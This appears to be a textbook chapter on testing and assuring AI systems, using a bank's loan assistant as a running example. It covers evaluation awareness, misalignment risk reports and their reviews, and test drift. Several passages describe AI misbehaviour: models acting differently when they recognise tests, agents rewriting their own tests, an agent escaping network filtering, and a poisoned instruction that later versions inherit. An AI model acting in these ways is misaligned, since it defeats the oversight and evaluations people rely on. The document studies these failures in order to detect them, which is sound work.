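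Field data include only the failures that somebody notices. If one in ten misled applicants complains, the bank could receive no complaints in a year of 50,000 conversations even though nearly 30 of them contained false terms. Loan officers should therefore read a random sample of conversations as well as the complaints. A vendor can pool records from many customers, but those customers use different documents and instructions, so their records are only partly relevant to the bank.

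The bank can also reduce the harm each failure does. If a loan officer confirms the repayment terms in writing before an applicant signs, a false term in the chat is less likely to commit anyone to a loan they cannot afford. It may still waste the applicant's time or put them off a suitable loan. Because these harms are smaller, the bank might accept one false term in 1,000 conversations, a limit it can check in about three weeks.

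## Properties that no test settles directly

The bank can use a few weeks of conversations to check whether the loan assistant stays within a limit on false repayment terms. It also has questions about the assistant that no set of inputs and outputs can settle.

### Five reasons a test falls short

| Reason | Example | What a test can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is that something never happens | The chat never reveals one applicant's income to another | Refute the claim with a single leak |
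| Nobody can stage the situation | The ranking stays accurate in a banking crisis worse than any in its training data | Try a milder version |
| The claim concerns an inner state | The assistant aims to inform applicants, not to sell them larger loans | Find behaviour that fits the claim or conflicts with it |
| The effect appears only at the scale of society | Lenders using the same model all delay the same people | Measure the delays at one lender |
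| The claim concerns a right or duty | The bank, not the vendor, should compensate a misled applicant | Establish some of the facts |

Extra tests help with some of these properties more than others. Testing more conversations lowers the upper bound on how often the chat leaks an income, though never to zero. It doesn't help the bank determine who should pay compensation.

Some situations are impossible to stage, and others are too dangerous. A bank cannot stage a banking crisis to test a model. A developer could test whether a model would copy itself to an outside server by giving it a real opportunity, but the model might then do it. The developer therefore builds a fake opportunity, and the model may detect that it is fake.

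Organisations can jointly affect society in ways that none of them can see. Suppose five lenders each wrongly put 10% of reliable applicants at the bottom of the queue. If their errors are independent, only about one reliable applicant in 100,000 will be at the bottom of all five queues. If the lenders share a ranking model, it could be as many as one in ten. Each lender would find the same 10% error rate in its own test in both cases. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) describes a similar failure, in which a fleet of driverless cars blocked an intersection for hours although each car was following its programmed logic.

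Accountability concerns who has a duty to answer for an AI system. Sifakis argues that responsibility has to stay with the people and organisations that build and run the system, because a machine has no freedom or livelihood to lose and so cannot be punished as a person can. A drill can show that the bank answers complaints within ten days, and its records can show who answers them, but whether that person ought to be the one answering is a question for law and ethics.

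### What tests can refute and what they can prove

Sifakis, who shared the 2007 Turing Award for work on formal verification, divides the properties of an AI agent into behavioural and cognitive ones. Behavioural properties, such as safety, security and usefulness, concern what the agent does and can be defined in terms of inputs and outputs. One counterexample can show that an agent lacks a behavioural property, but no finite number of passed tests can prove that the property holds in every situation.

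The same is true of conventional software, but there engineers can also build a mathematical model of the program and prove things about it, or measure coverage, such as the share of statements and branches that their tests have run. Sifakis sees no equivalent for neural networks, because activating every artificial neuron in a driving system would not cover the traffic situations that matter.

Testers of conventional systems also save effort by trying the hardest cases and assuming the system can handle easier ones. Sifakis cites driving simulations in which this assumption failed, and warns that a vehicle that gets through a complex intersection may still fail at a simpler one. The loan assistant could likewise explain early repayment on a joint loan correctly and then misquote the rate on an ordinary loan.

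Cognitive properties concern what an agent knows, which rules it takes into account and how it reaches decisions. Sifakis illustrates them with a condition for dishonesty:

says(*x*, *p*) ∧ knows(*x*, ¬*p*)

An agent is dishonest if it asserts something that its own store of knowledge represents as false. If the loan assistant quotes 6.9% for a loan whose rate is 9.9%, a tester can observe the assertion but cannot look up whether the assistant represents it as false, because a language model has no list of beliefs to consult. Quoting a false rate is a behavioural failure whatever its cause, but a tester cannot tell from the output alone whether it was a mistake or a lie.

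According to Sifakis, nobody has yet defined cognitive properties rigorously enough for current AI systems, and much work on "responsible AI" measures behaviour and then draws conclusions about these properties. For example, a chatbot's racist remark breaks a behavioural requirement, but it does not show that the chatbot chose to break a moral rule.

As a remedy, Sifakis proposes building agents around an explicit knowledge base of their goals, norms and beliefs, which an inspector could read. Sifakis accepts that this would not guarantee that the knowledge was correct or that the agent would follow its norms. The inspector would also have to check that the entries drive the agent's decisions, which is the same difficulty the bank has with explanations that are plausible but not faithful.

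### Where the argument is too strong

Sifakis is right about claims that cover every possible situation, but the bank often needs only a weaker claim. For example, 300 conversations without a failure support a failure rate below about 1%. Sifakis objects that AI testers have no coverage criterion under which more tests bring a corresponding gain in confidence. For average failure rates, however, random sampling from real use does bring such a gain, provided the system and its use stay the same, and it requires no knowledge of the system's internals. Random sampling fails against attackers and for very rare disasters, and such disasters are a large part of Sifakis's concern about vehicles.

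Some sets of inputs are also small enough to test completely, such as the 180 loan values that software could copy into fixed wording. Passing every test then proves the claim for that version of the software and the table.

Sifakis is also too pessimistic about proofs, because engineers can sometimes prove a claim about a whole system from the conventional software around its neural network. Sifakis concludes that formal results on neural networks cannot support such claims, since they mostly cover restricted properties, such as whether an output stays the same when an input changes slightly. Suppose, however, that every answer has to pass through a checker, and a proof shows that the checker never releases a percentage that is missing from the current loan table. Then no applicant will see such a percentage in the chat, whatever the language model writes. Sifakis grants that constraints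 like this can be useful for safety but points out that they do not show that the agent understands the rule, though that understanding hardly matters to an applicant reading an interest rate.

Tests can also refute some claims about cognitive properties. For example, Sifakis treats consistency as part of rationality, and the evidence that driving agents are inconsistent comes from observing how they drive.

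### The goal alignment test

OWASP's goal alignment test checks for systems that score well without doing what their owners wanted. The term "goal alignment" refers to an inner state, but a tester can observe only behaviour.

The bank wants its ranking model to predict repayment, but fears that it has learned to copy the former loan officers instead. A model doing either would rank most past applications the same way. The tester therefore looks for cases where the rankings would differ, such as applicants from districts the officers usually turned down who won approval from a manager on appeal and then repaid. Suppose the bank finds 200 of these applicants and the model ranks most of them near the bottom.

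The tester has observed 200 positions in a queue and inferred that the model copies the officers, but other explanations fit the same positions. For example, many of these applicants may have had short employment histories, which do predict default among other borrowers. The tester can rule that explanation out by comparing applicants with similar histories from different districts, but there will be others. Whatever the explanation, the bank has found a fault in the ranking and can start to repair it.

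A good result is harder to use than a bad one. If the model ranks the 200 applicants well, the bank can expect it to rank similar applicants well, although people who won an appeal may not be typical of their district. To predict what the model will do in circumstances unlike any in the test, the bank would need to know what goal the model has learned. The test may not reveal this, because two different goals can produce the same rankings in every case tested and different rankings in the next recession.

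The bank doesn't need the word "goal" to describe this ranking model. The model receives a fixed set of figures and returns a score, so a claim about how well it ranks certain groups of applicants is specific enough to test. Claims about goals are more useful for agents that make plans and use tools, because such agents meet situations that nobody anticipated. But past behaviour is also the weakest guide in those situations. The Alan Turing Institute's *Agent Goal Misalignment Testing* lists, among the limits of such tests, that an agent may behave well under test and differently in deployment.

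### Models that recognise tests

An agent might behave differently in tests because it can tell when it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, meaning it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation 83% of the time. People scored 0.92, and guessing would score 0.5. The model and the people both did better with transcripts of agents at work than with chats.

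Some researchers count how often models mention, unprompted, that they might be in a test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that the model did so in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. That figure omits any cases in which the model recognised the test but didn't mention it.

Vohra and Ravikiran found a much higher rate with their four identical applications, although the models' answers depended heavily on whether they chose from a list or used their own words. These three sources measured different things, so their figures cannot show whether evaluation awareness is increasing.

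A clean test result is weaker evidence of good behaviour when the model can recognise tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real situations of a certain kind but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. Testers will see misbehaviour in only 1% of their trials. If they see none in 300 trials, only about 60 of those trials were informative, so the upper bound on the real rate is about 5% instead of 1%. If the model recognises every test, testers learn nothing about its behaviour in real use, even from a million clean trials.

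A model may also recognise a test and still behave as it otherwise would, so testers have to find out whether recognition changed its behaviour. They can compare trials in which the model mentions a test with trials in which it does not, but the two sets may differ in other ways. Anthropic's researchers intervened more directly in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing internal patterns associated with recognising tests. Misaligned behaviour became more common in some cases, which suggests that recognition had been making the results look better.

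Evaluation awareness can also make bad results ambiguous. A model that threatens an imaginary executive in an obviously artificial story may be playing along. The developer still has a failure to investigate, but cannot be sure that the model would threaten a real person.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

AI developers already have to make decisions that depend on what their models would do in situations they cannot stage. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the company argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models is low. Misalignment here means that a model acts in ways its developers did not intend. The argument has eight main claims:

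1. The models are unlikely to have strong capabilities that they conceal.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Unknown misalignment that is severe and pervasive is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment that depends on context is low.
5. Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment.
6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment.
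7. The company has considered enough of the ways that harm could happen.
8. The risk from misalignment that somebody engineers deliberately is low.

The third claim is the closest to an untestable one. Anthropic supports it with four arguments, based on experience with its earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training processes, the processes it used to train the current models, and its assessment of those models' alignment. The second and third support only "somewhat unlikely", so "very unlikely" depends on combining the arguments. Combining them is reasonable if they would fail for different reasons. But if models hide misalignment whenever they recognise a test, the record of the earlier models and the assessment of the current ones could both be misleading for the same reason. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of its argument that evaluation awareness may be more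 common than it believes.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, published a review of this argument on 20 October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

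If a model is safe because it lacks the skill to cause a catastrophe, a more skilful successor may not be safe, even if nothing else changes. The bank could similarly argue that its loan assistant cannot move money because it has no access to accounts. That is a strong argument while the assistant lacks access, but it no longer holds if somebody grants it.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers state that they did not change any of their conclusions during the publication process.

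Earlier reviews followed a similar pattern. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk from models deployed in summer 2025 was "very low, but not fully negligible", and published an internal review and one by METR alongside it. METR (2026) reviewed a later report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was very low, but found several of the supporting claims weak. If a conclusion is correct but the argument for it is poor, people who rely on it have little warning of when it will stop being correct.

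Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outside reviewers can yet verify claims about such properties. AI companies do not make standardised safety claims that reviewers could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies do report results on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra notes that it is hard to tell whether training has made a model more aligned or only taught it to do well on the benchmarks.

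### Substitutes for a direct test

**Proxy measures** are measurable quantities used in place of a property that can't be measured directly. The bank cannot observe whether loan officers think critically about the ranking, but its software can record how often they open an applicant's file before approving a loan. A proxy can track the property less closely once people have a reason to improve the number. If the bank sets a target of 95% of files opened, officers can meet it by opening files and closing them without reading them. The bank should therefore compare the proxy with the results of reliance drills from time to time and avoid using it to set bonuses.

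Formal proof works for parts of a system that engineers can describe mathematically, such as a differentially private training procedure. A proof covers only the stated property under the stated assumptions. For example, the checker that blocks percentages missing from the loan table will still release one that belongs to a different loan, and it may not recognise "just under seven percent" as a percentage.

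**Examination of a model's internals** looks for the inner state itself. One method is to train a probe, a small classifier that recognises a pattern in the model's internal activity, such as the one that accompanies false statements. Training requires examples in which researchers already know whether the model was lying. They usually get these by instructing a model to lie, so the probe may learn to recognise the instruction instead of the lie. It may then miss a model that deceives without being told to, and researchers have few confirmed examples of such deception to test the probe on. The bank probably can't use this method at all, because a vendor that rents out a language model normally gives customers no access to the model's internals.

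**Limits on what the system may do** make its goals matter less. The loan assistant cannot approve loans or send money, so the bank does not need to know whether it would misuse those powers. These limits can fail, as they did when an OpenAI agent reached the internet through a gap in the network filtering. They also restrict only direct action, so an assistant that cannot approve a loan can still influence the officer who does by how it orders the queue. Each added limit also makes the assistant less useful, so the bank will be under pressure to relax the limits.

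### An assurance case for one claim

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. UK regulators have required a version for offshore oil and gas installations since the 1990s. The author states a claim, divides it into smaller claims that together imply it, and attaches evidence to each. A good case also lists the facts that would defeat each claim if found, so others know what to look for.

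The bank's data protection officer might write one for the claim that, in version 4 of the loan assistant, an applicant using the chat cannot obtain another applicant's income. The argument goes through the routes by which the figure could reach the wrong person:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The document search returns only the applicant's own files | A proof of the access rule; attempts to fetch one applicant's file with another's login | Two applicants with the same customer number |
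| Conversations stay separate | Inspection of the code; attacks from one conversation on an invented income in another | Temporary storage that mixes conversations when the chat is busy |
| The language model has not memorised applicants' data | The vendor's contractual promise not to train on the bank's chats | A vendor employee who copies the chats into a training set by mistake |
| No other route exists | A map of every place the income goes, which an auditor has traced through the live system | A system missing from the map |

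All four smaller claims have to be true. If the officer is 95% confident in each, the chance that all four are true is between 80% and 95%, depending on how closely the possible errors are related. These percentages are judgements rather than measurements, but they show that a conclusion that depends on four fairly safe claims can be less safe than each of them.

The third claim has the weakest evidence because the bank has only a promise to support it. The bank can rely less on that promise by removing names and account numbers before it sends text to the vendor. A memorised income would then be harder to connect to a person, though an unusual job title might still identify someone.

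The fourth claim is another "never" claim. The assurance case still has a part that no test can settle, but that part now concerns a map of the bank's own systems instead of a language model's behaviour, and an auditor can check the map line by line.

Assurance cases are most vulnerable to the motives of the people who write them. An officer who expects the launch to go ahead will find supporting evidence more easily than objections, and a tidy diagram can make a weak argument look complete. The bank should therefore give an internal auditor the time and authority to attack the case, and publish the auditor's objections alongside the case, including those the officer could not answer. If the auditor finds that the chat sometimes emails a summary to applicants, and the email system is not on the map, the fourth claim fails and the officer has to withdraw the case until someone has examined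 that route.

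## Repeating the tests as the system changes

The data protection officer's assurance case covers version 4 of the loan assistant. When the bank releases version 5, the officer has to check which evidence still applies. Some evidence can expire even if the version number stays the same, because the vendor may alter the model or applicants may start asking different questions. Continuous validation means repeating tests and monitoring the system throughout its life so that the evidence stays current.

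### What makes a result expire

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New version of the language model | False repayment terms, wrong refusals, payslip reading, prompt injection, leaks, paired fairness tests |
| Changed instructions to the model | False terms, both kinds of refusal error, prompt injection |
| New tool, such as sending email | Permissions, indirect prompt injection, the map of where incomes go |
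| New loan documents | Questions about the new terms, access rules, hidden instructions |
| Retrained ranking model | Calibration, error rates by group, poisoning, membership inference |
| Silent update by the supplier | A check for changes, then the tests for a new model version |
| Drift in applicants' questions or finances | Failure rates on a fresh sample, calibration, error rates by group |
| New attack | That attack and variations of it, wherever outside text enters the system |

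Changing one part of the system can affect others. If a new language model reads payslips differently, the ranking model receives different figures, so the bank has to compare the queue before and after the change. If a second model evaluates the assistant's answers, the bank also has to check that model again.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of drift. In data drift, the inputs change. For example, after interest rates rise, many more applicants may ask about payment holidays, which last year's test questions hardly mention. In concept drift, the right answer to the same input changes. After a recession, applicants with the same income and debts may default more often than before. The bank can spot data drift within weeks by comparing recent questions with its test sample. Concept drift in the ranking may take a year or more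 to show, because borrowers have to miss payments first.

The bank should avoid changing the model and its instructions at the same time. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for companies, rates a combined change as the riskiest kind of update and recommends testing each change separately before testing them together. Otherwise, a tester who sees a worse result can't tell which change caused it.

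### Changes that nobody announces

A company that rents a language model sends its requests to an address called an endpoint. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025) monitored 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months. They sent each endpoint a one-letter prompt and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible next words. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, a customer using one endpoint has about a 58% chance of at least one change in a year.

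No supplier confirmed any of these changes. Of the four that the researchers contacted, two did not reply and two declined to give details. The rate of changes varied widely, from 2.2 a year at Fireworks to none at OpenAI, although zero changes in 6.9 endpoint-years is consistent with a rate of about 0.4 a year.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the endpoints on the marketplace they surveyed return such probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, they therefore built a detector that needs only the model's replies. It uses prompts for which the model is almost evenly split between two replies, so even a tiny change in the model affects which one it gives. Over 23 days, the detector found lasting changes at eight of 53 endpoints. One supplier confirmed in its public changelog that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely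 different model. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year. But the detector can't show whether a change matters, so an alarm should prompt the bank to run its own tests.

Sometimes the supplier doesn't know that its product has changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes bugs that degraded its Claude models in August and September 2025. One bug sent requests to the wrong servers, affecting 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic's evaluations did not catch the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to find the cause.

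*Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small manual study, reports that a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. An unannounced model update could explain this, but so could ordinary randomness in the model's answers. The bank needs repeated runs to tell the two apart.

### A working schedule

The bank runs a short automated test suite on every change. The suite might contain 50 questions with known answers, a few old prompt injections and an attempt to open another applicant's file. It has to be quick and cheap to run, or engineers will skip it.

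*Small but Mighty* (2026) tried short test suites on 470 revisions to the code of a programming agent. The suites rejected 59.9% of the revisions that changed the agent's behaviour and missed the other 40.1%, while the project's existing tests rejected only 25.3%. The short suites also wrongly rejected 4% of the revisions that left behaviour unchanged. Each decision took 3.5 seconds.

Results also depend on which agent is tested. *AdaT²* (2026) compared three test suites on customer service agents with planted faults. For an airline agent, the best suite found all eight faults and the worst found five. For a retail agent, all three suites missed the same four faults, including a wrong rule about when customers may cancel an order.

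The short suite can also record whether the assistant answered each request, refused it or passed it to a person. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of requests for which this outcome changes between consecutive versions. If the new version refuses 12 of 400 requests that the old one answered, staff can read all 12 and decide whether the change is an improvement. This measure misses cases where both versions answer but quote different interest rates, so the bank must also check whether the answers are correct.

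**Before each release**, the bank runs the full suite, including the fairness comparisons, the 300 conversations about repayment and attacks by testers who adapt. This catches side effects that a narrower suite misses. In April 2026, Anthropic told its programming tool, Claude Code, to keep its final responses to 100 words unless a task needed more detail. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing. One evaluation in a broader set then showed a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the instruction four days after release. It now plans to run a broad suite for every change to these instructions.

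The instruction was one of three changes behind six weeks of complaints (also covered in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, 2026). Another change introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions idle for over an hour. The bug got past code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Testers rarely leave sessions idle that long, as customers do every day.

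The bank should compare versions question by question, since a new version can score higher on average and still fail questions the old one got right. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied five updates within families of small open models. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points. But on one set of programming problems, where the old versions had answered 43 to 125 correctly, each new version got 10 to 17 of those wrong, which is at least 8%.

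The cost of a full suite depends mainly on how many times the bank repeats each test. In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) calculates that detecting a ten-point fall in an agent's success rate takes about 100 trials per scenario. With 50 scenarios and complex runs at $5 to $15 each, one full test would cost $25,000 to $75,000. Simple runs are much cheaper. Bhardwaj's 7,605 trials, for example, cost $227 in total. Stopping each test once the evidence was clear reduced the number of trials by 78%.

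**While the system is in use**, loan officers read a random sample of real conversations. At five minutes each, 100 conversations a week take about eight hours. Sampling can reveal questions missing from the test suite and faults that appear only on the live system. *AI Assurance* warns that monitoring only technical errors and response times will miss drift, because a slightly wrong answer causes neither an error nor a delay. However, a weekly sample of 100 will seldom include a rare fault.

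The bank reviews the whole scheme once a year and after any serious incident. Staff ask whether the list of possible failures is still complete, whether the thresholds make sense and whether people now use the assistant for something new. The review may take several people a few weeks, but it gives them a chance to notice a kind of failure that no test covers. After an incident, they also add the case to the short suite and find out how long the fault had existed.

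### False alarms across many tests

Suppose the bank runs all 32 OWASP tests, and each one wrongly reports a deterioration 5% of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that a sound system raises at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95<sup>32</sup> ≈ 81%

Each run produces 1.6 false alarms on average. Staff who have to investigate false alarms at nearly every release may start to ignore real ones.

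The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted overall false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With 32 tests and a 5% limit, each test may raise a false alarm only 0.05/32, or about 0.16%, of the time. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, even if the tests are not independent.

But the bank misses more faults at the stricter level. If a test that averages results over many cases has an 80% chance of detecting a certain deterioration at the 5% level, that chance falls to about 32% at the stricter level. The bank would need about 2.3 times as many cases to get it back to 80%.

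It is often better to repeat only the tests that raised an alarm, using fresh cases, and to act only if the second result agrees with the first. With 32 independent tests at the 5% level, a sound system then has about an 8% chance of at least one confirmed false alarm. The test in the example would detect the fault in both runs 64% of the time. If the system were sound, the bank would repeat fewer than two tests per release on average.

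The bank should not wait for a second result if the chat reveals another applicant's income.

### Checking live data every week

Repeated checks of live data cause a similar problem. Suppose the officers add each week's sample to the earlier ones and test, at the 5% level, whether the failure rate has changed. Even if it hasn't, there is about a 32% chance of at least one false alarm within 50 weeks. If they carry on indefinitely, they are certain to get one. Sequential methods solve this by setting a limit that stays valid however often people look.

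One such method keeps a running score that starts at 1. Suppose the bank tolerates false terms in 1% of conversations and wants to notice a rise to 3%. Each conversation with a false term multiplies the score by 3 (0.03/0.01), and each conversation without one multiplies it by about 0.98 (0.97/0.99). If the true rate is 1% or less, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, or 5%.

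Five false terms in the first 100 conversations would bring the score to about 35 and raise an alarm, while four evenly spread ones would bring it only to about 11. If the true rate were 3% from the start, the alarm would take about 270 conversations on average, or nearly three weeks of samples.

A long run of clean conversations pushes the score far below 1, which would delay a later alarm. The bank can reset the score every month, but each reset adds another 5% chance of a false alarm. Raising the threshold from 20 to 240 would keep the total chance of a false alarm over 12 months within 5%, but would slow detection.

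*PACE* (2026) uses a similar method to decide whether an agent should adopt a change to itself. It runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and counts only the tasks that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. The method limits the chance of adopting a useless change, but the limit applies to each proposed change separately, so an agent that tries 100 useless changes at the 5% level could still adopt up to five of them on average.

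### How a test suite wears out

A fixed test suite makes versions easy to compare, but it becomes less informative with use, partly because the tests can leak into training data. If the bank's test questions and answers appear on a public website, or in chat logs that the vendor uses for training, the next model may memorise them and could then pass without being any better at answering real applicants.

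A suite can also become less informative without any leak, because engineers tune the system to it. Suppose they try 20 sets of instructions on the same 300 questions and keep the one with the highest score. If all 20 are really 90% accurate and their errors are independent, the one they keep will score about 93%. The extra three points are luck, and they will disappear when applicants ask new questions.

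Pu and colleagues describe a study in which agents rewrote their own tests. The agents' internal results stayed good while their performance on protected tests got worse. Requiring changes to pass external tests reduced the damage. The bank's engineers would use their tests far less heavily than these agents did, so the bank's suite should stay useful for longer.

The main remedy is for engineers to use one set of questions during development and an independent tester to use another before release. The second set also becomes less useful as a test if engineers see its detailed results. Pu and colleagues describe a method called REUSE, which reveals only whether a new version passed. Engineers learn much less about the questions than they would from a list of failures, but faults are harder to repair. The tester could instead describe the type of fault and let the engineers write their own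 examples.

The bank also has to renew its questions. Every three months, it might replace a third of the held-back set with questions based on recent conversations, and test the current version on both old and new questions. If the assistant scores 97% on the old questions and 91% on new ones that loan officers consider equally difficult, the old set probably overstates its performance. *RADE* also recommends testing each update on both a permanent set and a fresh one. The permanent set shows whether old faults have returned, and the fresh one gives a better estimate of current performance.

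### Systems that change themselves

Some agents can change their own instructions, memories, tools or code, so the version a tester approves may be gone within days. In their October 2026 survey, Pu and colleagues assess such systems at three levels: each change, the later versions that inherit it, and the procedure that generates and accepts changes, if the system can revise that too.

Later versions of a system can inherit a fault even after its cause is gone. The survey describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which poisoned practice tasks led an agent to add a permanent instruction to skip a website security check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further development on clean tasks. A tester who examined only the most recent change could have missed the fault.

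To find out whether a revised procedure for improving a system is better than the old one, testers can start two copies of the system from the same state and apply the old procedure to one and the new procedure to the other, with the same tasks and budget. They then compare the resulting versions. Researchers rarely do this. Pu and colleagues cite a review of 26 studies that claimed to improve an improvement procedure. Only four compared the earlier and later procedures with identical starting points and matched budgets.

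If the bank let the loan assistant change itself, it would have to approve the process for making changes as well as each new version. The bank should decide which parts the assistant may edit and prevent it from changing the tests, pass marks and stop controls. Pu and colleagues also propose that a series of versions should fail if any scheduled assessment finds a breach of a mandatory requirement. If an assessment found that version 6 had leaked a customer's income, the series would fail even if versions 5 and 7 had no breaches.

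Meucci recommends being able to roll an AI system back to an earlier version when it drifts. If the system can change itself, restoring the old code may not be enough, because harmful material can survive in memories or saved files. Rolling back also doesn't undo actions the system has already taken, such as sending an email.

### What live monitoring can see

OWASP recommends security tests before deployment and continual automated checks for bias and stale models. The benefits and blind spots of live monitoring differ by domain.

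For security, the bank can monitor for known attack texts, bursts of messages from one account and payslips whose figures don't match the application. This monitoring will miss an attack that looks like ordinary use. A month without alerts could mean that nobody attacked the assistant or that nobody noticed the attack, so the bank should occasionally run a harmless attack to test the monitoring.

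For privacy, software can check outgoing messages for account numbers that belong to someone else. It is less likely to catch membership inference, because the attacker's questions may look normal. It also can't show what the vendor does with the chats, or whether the bank has a lawful purpose for using them. Monitoring creates a privacy risk too, since the logs are another record of applicants' incomes that the bank has to protect and eventually delete.

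For responsible AI, the bank can track refusals, complaints and, if it holds the necessary data, waiting times for different groups. For small groups, it may take months of data to distinguish a real difference from chance. The bank still won't learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid, or whether people understood the explanations they were given. Applicants who give up halfway through a chat rarely complain, so the bank could phone a random sample of them and ask why they left.

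## Combining the results: conflicts, gaps and single scores

The officer who must approve the loan assistant now has to make one decision from a folder of test results, inspection notes and arguments. These are separate because the bank divided trustworthiness into parts. When a tester finds that the assistant has leaked someone's income, the data protection officer knows who should handle it, and engineers can rerun the same test after the repair. The bank can also compare two vendors by giving both models the same questions. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) compared 121 language models this way, using 46 tests of nine properties.

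Separate results can still mislead the officer. Fixing one property may have made another worse, parts that passed when tested alone may fail when connected, and a summary score may hide a serious weakness.

### When improving one property harms another

Researchers found such conflicts before chatbots were common. Adversarial training defends image classifiers against evasion attacks by including altered pictures in the training data. Aleksander Madry and colleagues reported in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018) that the method raised one network's accuracy under attack from 3.5% to 45.8% but lowered its accuracy on ordinary pictures from 95.2% to 87.3%.

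Differentially private training reduces accuracy more for some groups than for others. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019), Eugene Bagdasaryan, Omid Poursaeed and Vitaly Shmatikov found that accuracy fell most for groups with few training examples. Their gender classifier was less accurate for Black faces than for white ones, and private training widened the gap.

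The same could happen at the bank. Suppose 50 of its 20,000 past borrowers are farmers whose income arrives once a year. The ranking model has only 50 records to learn that pattern from, and the noise added to protect privacy may hide it. NIST warns that privacy techniques can reduce accuracy when data are sparse, which can affect fairness. The fair lending manager would see farmers waiting longer but might never suspect that a privacy measure was the cause.

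Research on language technology was slower to study such conflicts. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), which reviews six years of a workshop on trustworthy language processing, dates the field's recognition of them to 2024. That year, researchers found that methods that improved fairness did not reliably improve explainability, or vice versa.

Like Desai and colleagues, Deniz and colleagues found a trade-off between safety and excessive caution. The correlation between jailbreak resistance and willingness to answer harmless requests was −0.39, so one accounts for only about 15% of the variation in the other. Privacy had little connection with most other properties. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the overall score rose from 78.0 to 81.8 while the privacy score fell from 91.1 to 69.4, so a buyer who read only the overall score would have seen an improvement and missed the fall in privacy. The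 privacy score combines tests of memorised personal data with questions about what is appropriate to disclose, so its fall doesn't measure the change in how often the model leaks data.

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compares models before and after training in step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy on one set of mathematics problems rose from 49.8% to 70.8%, but the safety score on adversarial prompts fell from 80% to 20%. The paper reports declines in six properties, but the figures come from different groups of models, so they don't show that any one model got worse on all six. In models trained on worked examples of reasoning, accuracy on ethical judgement fell from 59% to 26%. This decline is hard to interpret because the models had mostly stopped answering, with refusals rising from under 1% to 83%.

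### Which conflicts are unavoidable

Apostol Vassilev, who supervises a research team at NIST, warns in GovLoop's *Building a Responsible AI* that the agency's seven characteristics are "not independent" and that people have to choose between them. In a NIST presentation, Vassilev says that no system can maximise all of them at once. Even if so, the bank only needs a system that is good enough on each. A conflict should affect the sign-off only if no available version meets all the requirements.

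Some conflicts are mathematical. No ranking can satisfy every definition of fairness when groups default at different rates, unless its predictions are perfect. Differential privacy, by definition, prevents a model from learning much from a pattern that only one borrower has. The restriction weakens as more people share the pattern, because the limit for a group of *k* records is *k* times ε. A thousand farmers could therefore influence the ranking far more than 50 could. More data would ease this conflict, but collecting it might raise new privacy questions.

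The conflict between blocking harmful requests and answering harmless ones is partly mathematical. Suppose a filter gives each message a danger score and blocks everything above a cutoff. Lowering the cutoff may catch more harmful messages, but it can never reduce the number of harmless ones blocked, so changing the cutoff can't reduce both errors at once. A filter that better distinguishes harmful messages from harmless ones can.

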